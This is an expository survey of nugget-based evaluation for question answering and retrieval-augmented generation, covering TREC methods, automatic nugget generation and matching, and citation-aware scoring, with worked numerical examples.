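| The wedding was at St. George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | 6 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| The Queen gave the couple their titles | okay | 4 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| The couple had a long courtship | vital | 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | okay | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
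| The marriages of Edward's siblings all ended in divorce | okay | 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Edward arranged for William to look more cheerful in a photo | okay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A response that conveys only the Queen's delight has a recall of 0 by the primary assessor's labels, because that assessor called the nugget okay. The pyramid gives the response 3 of the 18 votes, or 0.17. Another method is to calculate recall separately for each set of labels and average the results. Recall is 1 for the assessor who called the Queen's delight the only vital nugget, 1/2 for a second assessor, 1/3 for a third and 0 for the other six sets, so the average is 0.20.

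The two methods give opposite rankings to a response with only the Queen's delight and a response with only the titles. Pooling scores the titles higher because they have more votes. Averaging scores the Queen's delight higher because it fully satisfies one person, while the titles satisfy no one more than halfway. Pooling also gives an assessor who calls three nuggets vital three times the influence of an assessor who calls only one vital, whereas averaging counts every set of labels equally.

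Dang and Lin trace the difference between pooling and averaging to two assumptions about users. Pooling assumes that some nuggets are interesting no matter who is asking, so each vote is evidence about the nugget. Averaging assumes that a nugget is interesting only to a particular person with a particular need, so each set of labels is evidence about one kind of user.

The wedding labels illustrate the objection that pooled weights don't describe any one person's preferences. The nine sets of labels contain eight different selections of vital nuggets, and none matches the pooled weights, which count the chapel twice as much as the courtship and three times as much as the divorces. A response with the two most popular nuggets, the chapel and the titles, has a pooled recall of 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56, but its recall is 1 for two of the nine sets and 0 for two others. The averaged recall of 0.54 does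 not show this spread either, but an evaluator who has computed it also has the nine separate scores and can see that some people would find the response useless.

Averaging prevents zeros just as well as pooling does. A response with a pooled score above zero must convey a nugget that at least one assessor called vital. The response then scores above zero under that assessor's labels, so its average is above zero too.

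Dang and Lin conclude that averaging suits evaluators and that pooling suits developers, who can use a separate weight for each nugget to train and tune their systems. In the 2006 trial the two methods gave nearly identical results, even on single questions, so the objection is more about what the score means than about which system scores higher. NIST chose pooling, and *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track*, by Dang, Kelly and Lin, reports that nugget pyramids became the official method for "Other" questions in 2007.

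### When documents or language models do the voting

Counting is easy to automate, and several recent projects count something other than people. Li and colleagues tested whether the number of source documents that mention a fact could replace the number of writers who choose it. Their program generated a large pool of candidate nuggets for each of 16 topics and picked 20 per topic in different ways. They then compared the resulting rankings of 59 runs with a ranking based on human-written nuggets.

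Picking the most common nuggets gave a Kendall's tau of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.59 from picking 20 at random. A classifier that used 19 qualities of each nugget, such as its clarity and its fit with the user's goal, reached 0.73. The classifier had an advantage because people had written its training examples of good nuggets. Frequency may have done poorly because the journalists who wrote the documents weren't answering the user's question, so a fact may recur in their articles as standard background. In the Pyramid method, by contrast, the writers all had the same task as the systems under test.

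In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) had nine language models summarize each article, used another model to split the summaries into SCUs, and grouped the SCUs by meaning. Each SCU's weight was the size of its group. They used the resulting scores to rank summaries as training material for a small summarization model. On news articles, the small model had a ROUGE-1 score of 44.8, compared with 43.8 for one trained without ranking, but it scored lower on BLEURT, a measure meant to capture meaning (51.7 against 53.3).

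Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, weigh factual errors by applying the same kind of count to reference answers from several models. In one of their examples, the question is which of China's ethnic minorities is the largest. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gets their population wrong, while another names the Han, who are the majority. If all claims count equally, each answer has one error, even though only the first answers the question correctly.

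The value of such votes depends on how independent the voters are. *References Matter* shows that summaries by language models vary less than those by people. Agreement among nine models may therefore be closer to one opinion repeated nine times than to nine people's separate judgments that a fact was worth including.

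## Language models write the nuggets and check the answers

An assessor writes one answer key per question but has to match it against every system's answer. In 2005, 72 runs answered TREC's 75 "Other" questions, whose keys averaged ten nuggets, so the assessors had to make more than 50,000 yes-or-no decisions. Lin and Demner-Fushman's *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* calls people "a bottleneck in the experimental cycle". Developers who wanted to know whether a change had improved their system could wait for the next yearly TREC or do a rougher evaluation themselves.

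TREC relied on people to match answers to nuggets because matching depends on meaning. One nugget described Al Sharpton as a "Harlem civil rights leader", and a system returned "New York civil rights activist", which is probably close enough. Another nugget was that capsaicin relieves the pain of shingles, but a system gave a similarly worded answer that credited an epilepsy drug, which is a different fact.

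### Word overlap, old judgments and automatic pyramids

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) tested whether counting words could replace the assessor at this step in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. Their program, POURPRE, finds the fragment of an answer that shares the most words with a nugget, then divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the nugget. If the nugget consists of the words A, B, C and D and the best fragment contains B, C and D, the match score is 3/4. The program doesn't combine matches from different fragments, which reduces accidental matches. The match scores then replace the assessor's decisions in TREC's formula, so recall is the sum of the vital nuggets' match scores divided by the number of vital nuggets.

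The Sharpton answer shares two of its nugget's four words, and the epilepsy answer shares three of its nugget's six. POURPRE therefore gives both 0.5, even though the first paraphrases its nugget and the second names the wrong drug.

Over many questions, such errors largely canceled out. Kendall's tau between POURPRE's ranking of the runs and the official one was 0.88 for 2003 and 0.83 for 2004. ROUGE, applied to all of a question's nuggets joined into one text, reached at most 0.84 and 0.79. Lin and Demner-Fushman then put ROUGE's word matching inside POURPRE's nugget-by-nugget scoring, and the hybrid did about as well as POURPRE. POURPRE's advantage apparently came from scoring each nugget separately and keeping TREC's labels and length allowance, with little of it due to how it compared words.

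For 2005, tau fell to 0.71. Lin and Demner-Fushman corrected the typos and shorthand in that year's answer keys (such as "wud" for "would"), but this made no difference to POURPRE and put ROUGE ahead of it. POURPRE also gave a poor score to the run that the assessors had ranked first. A trained librarian had written that run, summarizing the documents, whereas the programs of the time mostly copied sentences from them. Leaving out the librarian's run raised tau only to 0.73, so most of the drop had some other cause. Still, the run showed that POURPRE could give poor scores to programs once they learned to write their own sentences, and Lin and Demner-Fushman expected that POURPRE might one day "outlive its usefulness".

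*Nuggeteer* (Marton and Radul, 2006) presents a program of the same name that reuses assessors' earlier judgments. If an assessor has already judged an identical piece of text, the program copies the verdict. For new text, it looks for words and short word sequences from the nugget's description, giving more weight to those that are rare or that appear in few of the question's other nuggets. It accepts the match if the total weight passes a threshold. Because Nuggeteer makes a yes-or-no decision on every nugget, developers can see which nuggets their system gained or lost after a change.

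Nuggeteer's tau for 2005 was 0.86, well above POURPRE's. But Marton and Radul warned against giving much weight to such comparisons, because the developers of both programs had picked the thresholds that worked best on the test data. When Marton and Radul chose thresholds without doing this, Nuggeteer's tau for 2003 fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

Marton and Radul also tried using past answers as extra descriptions of a nugget, with mixed results. One system had returned a sentence about Aaron Copland's music that called him "a Brooklyn-born Jew of Russian lineage", and the assessor had matched it to the nugget about Copland's birth in Brooklyn. Another system returned the same sentence cut off just before "Brooklyn". The fragment shared so many word pairs with the earlier answer that Nuggeteer gave it credit for the birthplace. Facts in new wording, however, tend to get too little credit. Developers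 could correct the program's guesses by hand, but correcting a single run took Marton and Radul about six hours.

Both programs needed an assessor's nugget list. *Automated Pyramid Summarization Evaluation* (Gao, Sun and Passonneau, 2019) presents PyrEval, which builds its own list from several human summaries. PyrEval splits the summaries' sentences into clauses and turns each clause into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for clauses with similar meanings. It groups similar clauses from different summaries into SCUs, weights them as the Pyramid method does, and matches new summaries to them by comparing vectors again. This let it match a student's "craftsmanship exhibition alongside a Scottish inn" to the art gallery and Scottish hotel in the human summaries.

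The better of PyrEval's two versions had correlations of 0.72 and 0.66 with manual Pyramid scores on student summaries about cryptocurrency and self-driving cars, slightly above ROUGE's 0.66 and 0.61. It did worse than ROUGE on machine summaries from a 2010 NIST test, where it agreed with the manual method about whether two systems differed significantly for at most 65% of pairs, compared with 80% for ROUGE. Gao and colleagues attribute some of PyrEval's errors to the program that splits sentences, which handles lists and conjunctions badly. In one case, PyrEval merged the claim that human error causes most car accidents with the claim that self-driving cars would lower insurance premiums, which human annotators had kept separate. Four or five people must also summarize the material on every topic before PyrEval can start.

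### AutoNuggetizer, step by step

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 with a test of RAG systems. The systems had to draw on 113 million passages to answer 301 questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", in up to 400 words each. Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer, a program that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write the answer keys and match them to the answers. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints AutoNuggetizer's instructions in full.

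1. Another program based on a language model, UMBRELA, grades how relevant passages are to the question. Every passage that it grades as at least "related" goes on to the next step.
2. GPT-4o receives the question, ten passages and the current list of nuggets, which is empty at first. It returns an updated list of at most 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, with the most important first. This repeats until the passages run out.
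3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay.
4. The program sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the first 20, which usually removes only okay ones.
5. For each answer, GPT-4o labels every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported, taking up to ten nuggets at a time.

The choice of passages limits what can become a nugget. In a parallel version of the procedure, NIST's assessors graded the passages. For a question about African rulers and the slave trade, an assessor gave the lowest grade to a passage about how profits lured many African rulers into continuing the trade. Information from that passage could enter the key only if another passage also contained it.

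In the third step, GPT-4o receives only the question and the nuggets, not the passages. The volunteers who labeled nuggets for Lin and Demner-Fushman's pyramids worked in much the same way. GPT-4o labels a larger share of nuggets vital than people do. NIST's assessors wrote their own nuggets for 20 topics and labeled 59% of them vital, while GPT-4o labeled 70% of its nuggets for the same topics vital.

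Pradeep and colleagues define two main scores for an answer:

vital strict = vital nuggets fully supported ÷ vital nuggets in the answer key

all strict = nuggets fully supported ÷ nuggets in the answer key

The official measure is vital strict, where "strict" means that partial support earns no credit. The 2024 report also has versions that give half credit for partial support, and a weighted score in which an okay nugget counts half as much as a vital one.

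Both scores measure only recall, so neither penalizes a false statement. TREC's old formula lowered the score of a long answer with few nuggets, but here the only check on length is the 400-word limit. Pradeep and colleagues found that longer answers generally scored higher.

### One answer scored against two keys

Pradeep and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". According to the sample answer, which GPT-4o also wrote, African rulers captured people inland and sold them to European traders on the coast for gold, guns and other goods, and their involvement was crucial to the trade's success. The table shows ten slightly shortened nuggets, five from the fully automatic key, which GPT-4o matched to the answer, and five from a key that a NIST assessor edited and matched.

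| Key | What African rulers did | Label | In the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | Captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | supported |
| Automatic | Waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | not supported |
| Automatic | Exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly supported |
| Automatic | Played a crucial part in the trade's scale | vital | supported |
| Automatic | Increased slavery within Africa | okay | partly supported |
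| Human-edited | Sold slaves to European traders | vital | supported |
| Human-edited | Sold war captives | okay | not supported |
| Human-edited | Sold criminals | okay | not supported |
| Human-edited | Sold debtors | okay | not supported |
| Human-edited | Did lasting harm to Africa | okay | not supported |

With the automatic nuggets, the answer fully conveys two of the four vital nuggets and two of the five overall, so vital strict is 2/4 = 0.50 and all strict is 2/5 = 0.40. With the human-edited nuggets, it fully conveys the only vital nugget but none of the other four, so vital strict is 1/1 = 1.00 and all strict is 1/5 = 0.20.

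These are samples from longer lists. On the full automatic key of 15 nuggets, the answer scores 4/9 = 0.44 for vital strict and 6/15 = 0.40 for all strict. On the full human-edited key of 18, it scores much lower, at 1/6 = 0.17 and 5/18 = 0.28, although the five-nugget sample suggested a perfect vital score.

Some of the gap comes from opinions about importance. The assessor started from a draft of 30 unlabeled, model-written nuggets. The edited key labels it "vital" that the rulers formed alliances with European traders and encouraged them to come to their ports, but only "okay" that the rulers received firearms.

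The rest comes from matching. Both keys contain the nugget that African rulers took captives to slave forts on the coast. The answer mentions taking people to the coast but not the forts. GPT-4o marked the nugget as supported, and the assessor marked it as not supported. GPT-4o was stricter about the firearms, giving only partial credit, while the assessor gave full credit because the answer mentions guns. The assessor wasn't entirely consistent either, accepting the nugget that the rulers benefited from the trade but not the one that it increased their wealth, even though the answer calls the trade "highly profitable for African rulers".

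Like some of TREC's assessors, GPT-4o writes redundant nuggets, even when instructed not to. When it worked from passages that NIST had graded, four of its eleven vital nuggets were about the rulers' involvement making the slave trade possible on a large scale, so an answer that made this one point could match all four. The edited key has only one nugget for this point. But the assessor also split a single nugget about selling war captives, criminals and debtors into three, so an answer that leaves out where the slaves came from loses three nuggets instead of one under the "all strict" score.

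These differences concern a single answer and matter much less in a run's average score.

### Longer questions in 2025

The following year, TREC replaced the short search queries with 105 "narratives" of two or three sentences. In one, the user wants to know how sports affect society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Such questions weren't readily available, so Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues had a program generate them from groups of related queries (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026).

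Language models then broke each narrative into at most ten "sub-narratives", such as "athlete compensation issues", and people reviewed and edited the result. A passage's grade now depends on how many sub-narratives it addresses. It gets a 2 for covering one and a 4, the highest grade, for covering four or more. Several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, draft nuggets separately, and GPT-4.1 merges the drafts and removes repetition. Either GPT-4.1 or an assessor then assigns each nugget to a sub-narrative.

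These assignments give a second score, sub-narrative coverage, which is the share of sub-narratives with at least one fully supported nugget. Upadhyay and colleagues list five nuggets for the sports question and give one answer's results.

| Nugget | Label | Sub-narrative | In the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | vital | Athlete compensation | supported |
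| The Olympics and World Cup foster national pride | vital | Cultural influence | partly supported |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | vital | Business | partly supported |
| Sports build community identity | okay | Societal impact | supported |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasts, sponsors and merchandise | okay | Business | not supported |

Vital strict is 1/3 because the answer fully conveys only one of the three vital nuggets. Coverage of these four sub-narratives is 2/4 because an okay nugget is enough to cover "societal impact". Coverage also limits the effect of duplicates, since four nuggets that make the same point would normally fall under one sub-narrative, which counts once. However, even a shallow answer gets full coverage if it has one good fact on every sub-narrative. In the setting with the most human work, the best run scored 0.39 for vital strict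 and 0.70 for coverage.

That setting combined edited nuggets with matching by NIST's assessors. In a second setting, GPT-4.1 matched the edited nuggets, and in a third, models did everything from nugget writing onward. All three settings start from nuggets that language models drafted, whereas in 2024 the assessors wrote some of the nugget lists from scratch. Starting from a draft saves time. In 2024, an assessor took about an hour per topic to edit a draft and about two and a half hours to write a new list. But Pradeep and colleagues had suggested that a draft might anchor the assessor's thinking, and the 2025 settings include no independently written lists to compare with the edited ones.

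### Nuggets from what makes one answer better

An automatic key can be accurate but of little use. If every strong system mentions that African rulers sold slaves to Europeans, a nugget for that fact doesn't help distinguish them. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, argue that models write too many such generic nuggets when they see only the question. Giving the models documents or answers to work from makes the nuggets more specific but also more numerous, so matching takes more work.

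In their alternative, PrefNugget, a language model compares every answer on a topic with those of four other systems and picks the better one each time. The program ranks the answers by wins minus losses. It then goes through the pairs, strongest first, and has the model write questions that the winner answers much better than the loser. The model should reuse questions from earlier pairs where it can, and each pair can add only one new question. The process stops at 20 questions or after 100 pairs.

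For a report on the rising demand for avocados, PrefNugget's first questions include how many liters of water it takes to grow each avocado in Morocco and how much the land suitable for avocados in Mexico could shrink by 2050. The model then grades every answer on every question from 0 to 5. Unlike the question-and-answer nuggets of Li and colleagues, PrefNugget's questions come without reference answers, so the model has to judge whether a figure for water use per avocado in Morocco is right.

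Dietz and colleagues compared PrefNugget with two simpler methods, also limited to 20 questions. GroundedNugget generates questions from single strong answers, and QueryOnlyNugget generates them from the user's request alone. They also tried PrefNugget and GroundedNugget with randomly chosen answers, and pooled the questions from all the methods. They used data from three TREC 2025 tasks, with NIST's official human rankings as the standard.

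No method was best in every comparison. PrefNugget came closest to the official ranking for sub-narrative coverage in the RAG test and did best on a task about giving readers background on news articles. The pooled questions worked best for vital strict in the RAG test, and all the methods did well on a report-writing task. Choosing strong answers instead of random ones always helped. Dietz and colleagues had no significance tests and treated differences in tau below 0.05 as negligible. The worst methods had a tau of about 0.6 and the best about 0.8, which means the worst put about 20% of system pairs in the wrong order and the best about 10%.

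QueryOnlyNugget was surprisingly strong on every task except news, often with as few as five questions. Dietz and colleagues suspect that the tests are too easy for modern models, or that the questions were predictable because TREC used language models to develop topics. The second explanation is plausible for the RAG test, given how Upadhyay and colleagues describe generating its narratives.

PrefNugget gets its best results when it scores an answer by its highest grade on any question, instead of its average grade. An answer that handles one of the 20 questions perfectly and ignores the rest therefore gets the top score for that topic. This may reproduce an official ranking, but it is no longer nugget recall, so a developer can't use it to measure how much an answer covers. Choosing questions that separate answers also changes which facts count as important. The method drops facts that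 every answer contains, however essential they are to the reader, and facts that every system missed. Dietz and colleagues accept this because they want a small set of questions that distinguishes between good systems, not a complete set.

### The case for automation

The strongest argument for automation is scale. TREC received 146 runs in 2024, or about 44,000 answers on 301 topics. NIST's assessors could fully judge 45 of the runs on 56 topics, or about 2,500 answers, whereas AutoNuggetizer scored every answer. Pradeep and colleagues say the automatic scoring incurs "only the cost of LLM inference" (running the model), and call the same job with human assessors "prohibitively expensive". Dietz and colleagues spent $700 running models for all their experiments. Matching is still the largest part of the work, though. In one PrefNugget experiment on the RAG data, comparing answers and writing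 questions took about 5,000 requests to the model, and grading took more than 21,000.

Automation also lets developers repeat a test whenever they like. Dietz and colleagues imagine a benchmark with a fixed set of questions and an automatic grader, so that a team can score a new system long after the assessors have finished. The scores will be comparable only if the grader stays the same because, as Pradeep and colleagues caution, a different model or set of instructions might match nuggets differently. Dietz and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b, which helps keep the grader unchanged because anyone can download the model and store a copy.

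A third argument is that nuggets have two decades of research behind them. Pradeep and colleagues see "minimal reinvention of the wheel" as their approach's biggest advantage, because findings that don't depend on language models still apply. The known weaknesses carry over too. An answer with no vital nuggets still scores zero, though this should happen less often now, since the automatic keys average about 14 vital nuggets and TREC's old ones had about four. But some of the most reassuring older findings, such as the stable rankings in Voorhees's pilot, came from replacing one assessor with another, so they don't show what happens when GPT-4o replaces an assessor.

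Keys written by language models also have a weakness that did not arise in the older research. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) warns that a competent RAG system can reproduce or approximate them because it also relies on a language model. The success of QueryOnlyNugget makes this a practical concern, because if a model can write useful test questions from the user's request alone, a system under test could do the same and write its answer to fit them.

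## Coverage should count only when the content is correct and sourced

A score based on recall alone, such as AutoNuggetizer's, does not penalize false statements. Suppose the second Mill Bridge answer also said that two people had died in a deck collapse that never happened. Its unweighted recall would still be 0.50. TREC's old length allowance might have lowered the score a little, but a true sentence of the same length would have lowered it just as much.

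Recall doesn't depend on where the information came from, either. A system that guesses cracks closed the bridge gets the same credit as one that found and cited the inspection report, though readers can check only the second system's answer against a source. Some researchers therefore want to measure whether a text's statements are correct, and to give credit for a nugget only if the text cites a source for it.

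### FActScore: splitting the text under test

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the usual procedure around. Instead of listing what a text should contain, they list what it does contain and look for each item in a trusted source:

FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports ÷ atomic facts in the text

An atomic fact is a short sentence with one piece of information, much like an SCU. To make counting manageable, Min and colleagues had the language model InstructGPT draft the list of facts for annotators to correct.

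FActScore (2023) tested three systems on biographies of 183 people. Annotators checked each fact against English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant, and only supported facts earned credit. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

FActScore is a form of precision, and it has the weakness that recall was meant to correct. Min and colleagues give the example of a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England. It covers her reign from 1553, her parents, the annulment of their marriage, her exclusion from the line of succession and the accession of her half-brother Edward VI. These facts are correct, but the biography never explains how Mary got back into the line of succession and became queen. Suppose an answer key had these six nuggets:

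- she was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon
- she lost her place in the succession after the annulment
- Parliament later restored her place
- she took the throne from Lady Jane Grey
- she married Philip of Spain
- she restored Catholicism and had Protestants burned

The biography conveys only the first two, so its recall is 0.33 even if its FActScore is a perfect 100%.

A system can also game its score by making only safe claims. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect factual precision. It therefore counts only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. Min and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the score, the number of facts per text and how often a system declines to answer.

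*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* describes an experiment that shows what each measure misses. GPT-4o answered each of 6,733 questions with a paragraph, then made two altered copies of each paragraph. One copy left out the most important piece of information and the other falsified it. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Type of question | Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
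| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Nugget recall | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Single answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Single answer | Nugget recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

Removing the key fact has almost no effect on FActScore, and falsifying it has little effect on recall for open-ended questions. The falsified copies make recall look a bit worse than it is, because some of them still contain the right answer. One identifies Geronimo as a Sioux leader but later identifies him as a member of a Chiricahua Apache band.

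Counting only vital claims makes precision more sensitive. For questions with a single answer, precision falls from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key fact is false. A stricter test, which rejects any answer with an unsupported vital claim, catches 90% of the falsified answers to these questions but also rejects 45% of the originals.

### Where the splitting goes wrong

Many later measures also split a text into claims and check each one. According to the survey in *VeriFastScore* (2025), SAFE uses GPT-4 to check the claims, while VeriScore leaves out opinions and suggestions and checks the rest with Google Search. *OpenFActScore* (2025) presents an open-source version of FActScore, and *MedScore* (2025) adapts the approach to medical answers.

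Splitting the text into facts and checking those facts both affect the score. A sentence with one error scores 0.50 if a program splits it into two facts and 0.75 if it splits it into four. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that FActScore can vary in this way for the same text. The program can also add claims the text never made or drop claims it did make, including false ones. *MedScore* reports that the choice of checking method also changed the scores greatly.

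FActScore also assumes that all facts matter equally, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. They say the method doesn't suit nuanced or debatable subjects.

Some successors try to add recall. SAFE gives full recall to any text with a set number of supported facts, regardless of which facts they are. That would reward the Mary I biography for being longer, even if it still left out how she became queen. VeriFact instead compares the text with a reference set of facts, which brings back something much like an answer key.

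### ARGUE: credit through the citation

Citations don't guarantee accuracy. In the biographies generated by Perplexity AI, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. Evaluators therefore have to check whether the cited document supports the sentence.

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) combines this check with nuggets in ARGUE, a framework for reports that cite documents from a fixed collection. Each nugget is a question with a list of acceptable answers, and the assessor links every answer to the documents that contain it. A report gets credit for a nugget only if one of its sentences answers the question and cites a document that supports the answer.

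Eight yes-or-no questions decide how each sentence affects the score:

- A sentence that answers a nugget question with a proper citation raises the score.
- A sentence lowers the score if the document it cites doesn't support it.
- A sentence also lowers the score if it makes a new claim that needs a citation and has none.
- A properly cited sentence that matches no nugget has no effect.
- Introductions and other sentences that need no citation have no effect.
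- A statement that the collection lacks some information raises the score if the key lists that information as missing, and otherwise lowers it.

Mayfield and colleagues regard nuggets as opinion, so they don't penalize properly cited extra material that someone else might have counted as a nugget. Instead, ARGUE relies on a length limit to stop systems from adding sentences in the hope of matching a nugget.

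In the worked example, a Hollywood reporter wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* were each the highest-grossing film, and how the studios brought audiences back. The key has five nuggets and the report has 16 sentences. Five sentences answer nugget questions with proper citations, but three of them answer the same question, about the rerelease of *Avatar* in China. The report therefore covers three of the five nuggets, for a recall of 3/5 = 0.60. The other 11 sentences have no effect on the scores, so precision is 5/5 = 1.00. That perfect precision is based on fewer than a third of the sentences, and the report never gives the years in which *Avatar* first took the record and won it back.

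ARGUE checks whether the cited documents support a report's claims, not whether the claims are true. Mayfield and colleagues assume that the documents are truthful and leave fact-checking them to others. If a document is wrong, a report that repeats its error with a citation gets full credit, while a report that corrects the error from another source loses points. Systems are easier to compare because they all work from the same documents, but a high score is evidence of accuracy only if those documents are accurate.

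### Why the nuggets are questions

The film example has four acceptable answers for when *Endgame* took the record: 2019, July 2019, July 20, 2019 and July 21, 2019. The two exact dates come from different documents, one of which uses the date in Taiwan. If nuggets were statements, the assessor would have to pick one date or write several overlapping nuggets. Because the nugget is a question, any of the four answers earns the same single credit, and each has its own list of documents that a report can cite.

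The list of answers also helps a judge recognize wrong ones. If "June" is acceptable and the exact date was 26 June, Mayfield and colleagues would list both, so that the judge doesn't accept "12 June" as a more precise version of "June". When sources disagree, about a disaster's death toll for example, the assessor decides whether the question allows more than one figure.

When a report draws on several languages, the question and its answers can be in English while the supporting documents are in Chinese or Russian. A system then gets the same credit whichever language it found the answer in. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends ARGUE to reports from multimodal sources. Its test data had no nuggets, so a language model turned existing reference claims into questions.

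Some questions need more than one answer. In *Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025), the automatic version of ARGUE, an OR nugget requires any one of its answers, while an AND nugget requires all of them, though they can come from different sentences. Mayfield and colleagues concede that the format still suits simple facts better than complex information spread over several sentences.

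Auto-ARGUE uses a language model for the judgments that require reading, such as whether a document supports a sentence, and looks up the rest in the key. A vital nugget can count for 1 and an okay nugget for 0.5. Walden and colleagues tested it on 51 runs from NeuCLIR, a 2024 TREC test in which systems wrote English reports from Chinese, Russian or Persian news. With human-written nuggets and Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, its rankings of the runs agreed well with the assessors', especially on whether citations supported their sentences.

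### RAGTIME 2025

TREC used this approach on a larger scale in RAGTIME, a 2025 test in which systems wrote reports from about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In one request, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants a report on theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu. Systems had to write each report twice, once in at most 2,000 characters and once in at most 10,000.

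As the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* describes, NIST's assessors worked in four phases.

1. They read documents that the systems had cited or retrieved, marked useful facts and translated them into English.
2. They chose the broad questions a good report should answer and wrote detailed question-and-answer nuggets, an average of 16 per request.
3. They judged whether each cited document fully, partly or not at all supported the sentence citing it.
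4. They marked which nuggets each sentence conveyed.

Because of the translations, one assessor could write a key without knowing all four languages. In the trial run, assessors stopped after the first phase, and a language model wrote the nuggets from the passages they had highlighted, an average of 146 per request.

The official measures are sentence support, nugget coverage and the F1 of the two. A sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it, and a nugget counts only if the sentence conveying it has that support. Suppose a report has ten sentences and the key has 12 nuggets. Eight sentences have full support, and they convey five nuggets between them:

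sentence support = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80

nugget coverage = 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.42

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.417 ÷ (0.80 + 0.417) ≈ 0.55

If the two unsupported sentences contain two more nuggets, plain recall would be 7/12, or 0.58, but this measure does not count those nuggets. Deleting the two sentences raises support to 1.00 but F1 to only 0.59. Finding good citations for them raises F1 to 0.74, so the measure gives system builders more reason to source a useful claim than to remove it.

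RAGTIME had thirteen participating teams, including the organizers, and received 61 report-writing runs. Assessors scored the short reports, and Auto-ARGUE used the assessors' nuggets to score both short and long reports. The table shows four runs' scores on short reports.

| Run | Coverage, people | Coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Support, people | Support, Auto-ARGUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NC State University, best run for coverage | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
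| Organizers' baseline | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Johns Hopkins team HLTCOE, best run for support | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Democritus University of Thrace, one English-only run | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

No run scored highest on both measures. The last run in the table had almost perfect automatic support but included almost none of the information the assessors wanted, and its automatic F1 was 0.02.

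Auto-ARGUE gave much higher scores than the assessors did, but the two evaluations ranked the runs fairly similarly. Run-level tau was 0.66 for support, 0.55 for coverage and 0.62 for F1. A tau of 0.55 means that the two evaluations put more than a fifth of all pairs of runs in opposite orders. On long reports, where only automatic scores exist, the best coverage rose from 0.50 to 0.64, presumably because the systems had more room.

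The *Overview* concludes that citation accuracy is "quickly becoming" a solved problem for systems that check their citations. The automatic scores fit that conclusion, but no run had a human support score above 0.65.

However, the human scores include judgments by GPT-5 mini, which the organizers used to fill in 7,961 of the 25,032 support judgments after an error in handing out the work left them undone. On 1,000 pairs that people had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. It apparently rejected nearly all the missing pairs, since the scores closely followed a version that counted every missing pair as unsupported. Counting them all as supported would have changed the ranking for support considerably, with a tau of only 0.48 between the two versions. The assessors' 0.64 may therefore be too low, just as Auto-ARGUE's 0.93 may be too high.

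### DoGMaTiQ: making the question-and-answer key

RAGTIME's assessors still wrote the nuggets. DoGMaTiQ, the program by Li and colleagues that selected nuggets by 19 qualities, writes them automatically, starting with documents that a search system found for the request.

1. A language model summarizes each document in its original language, then writes one to six question-and-answer pairs in English. Summarizing first keeps the model from asking about minor details.
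2. A small model finds questions with similar meanings, and a larger one confirms which are paraphrases. The program merges these into one question with several answers, each still linked to its document.
3. A language model removes implausible or contradictory answers and decides whether a nugget needs one answer or all of them.
4. The classifier picks the best 20 nuggets.

On RAGTIME runs, DoGMaTiQ's ranking had a tau of 0.73 with the ranking from human-written nuggets. Auto-ARGUE did the matching for both keys, and any matching errors that affected both alike would raise that figure. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the automatic rankings with rankings for which people both wrote and matched the nuggets. Auto-ARGUE did the matching for all the keys in this table.

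| Source of the nuggets | Tau with people, RAGTIME | Tau with people, NeuCLIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human assessors | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| DoGMaTiQ | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 20 random nuggets from DoGMaTiQ's pool | 0.37 | 0.55 |

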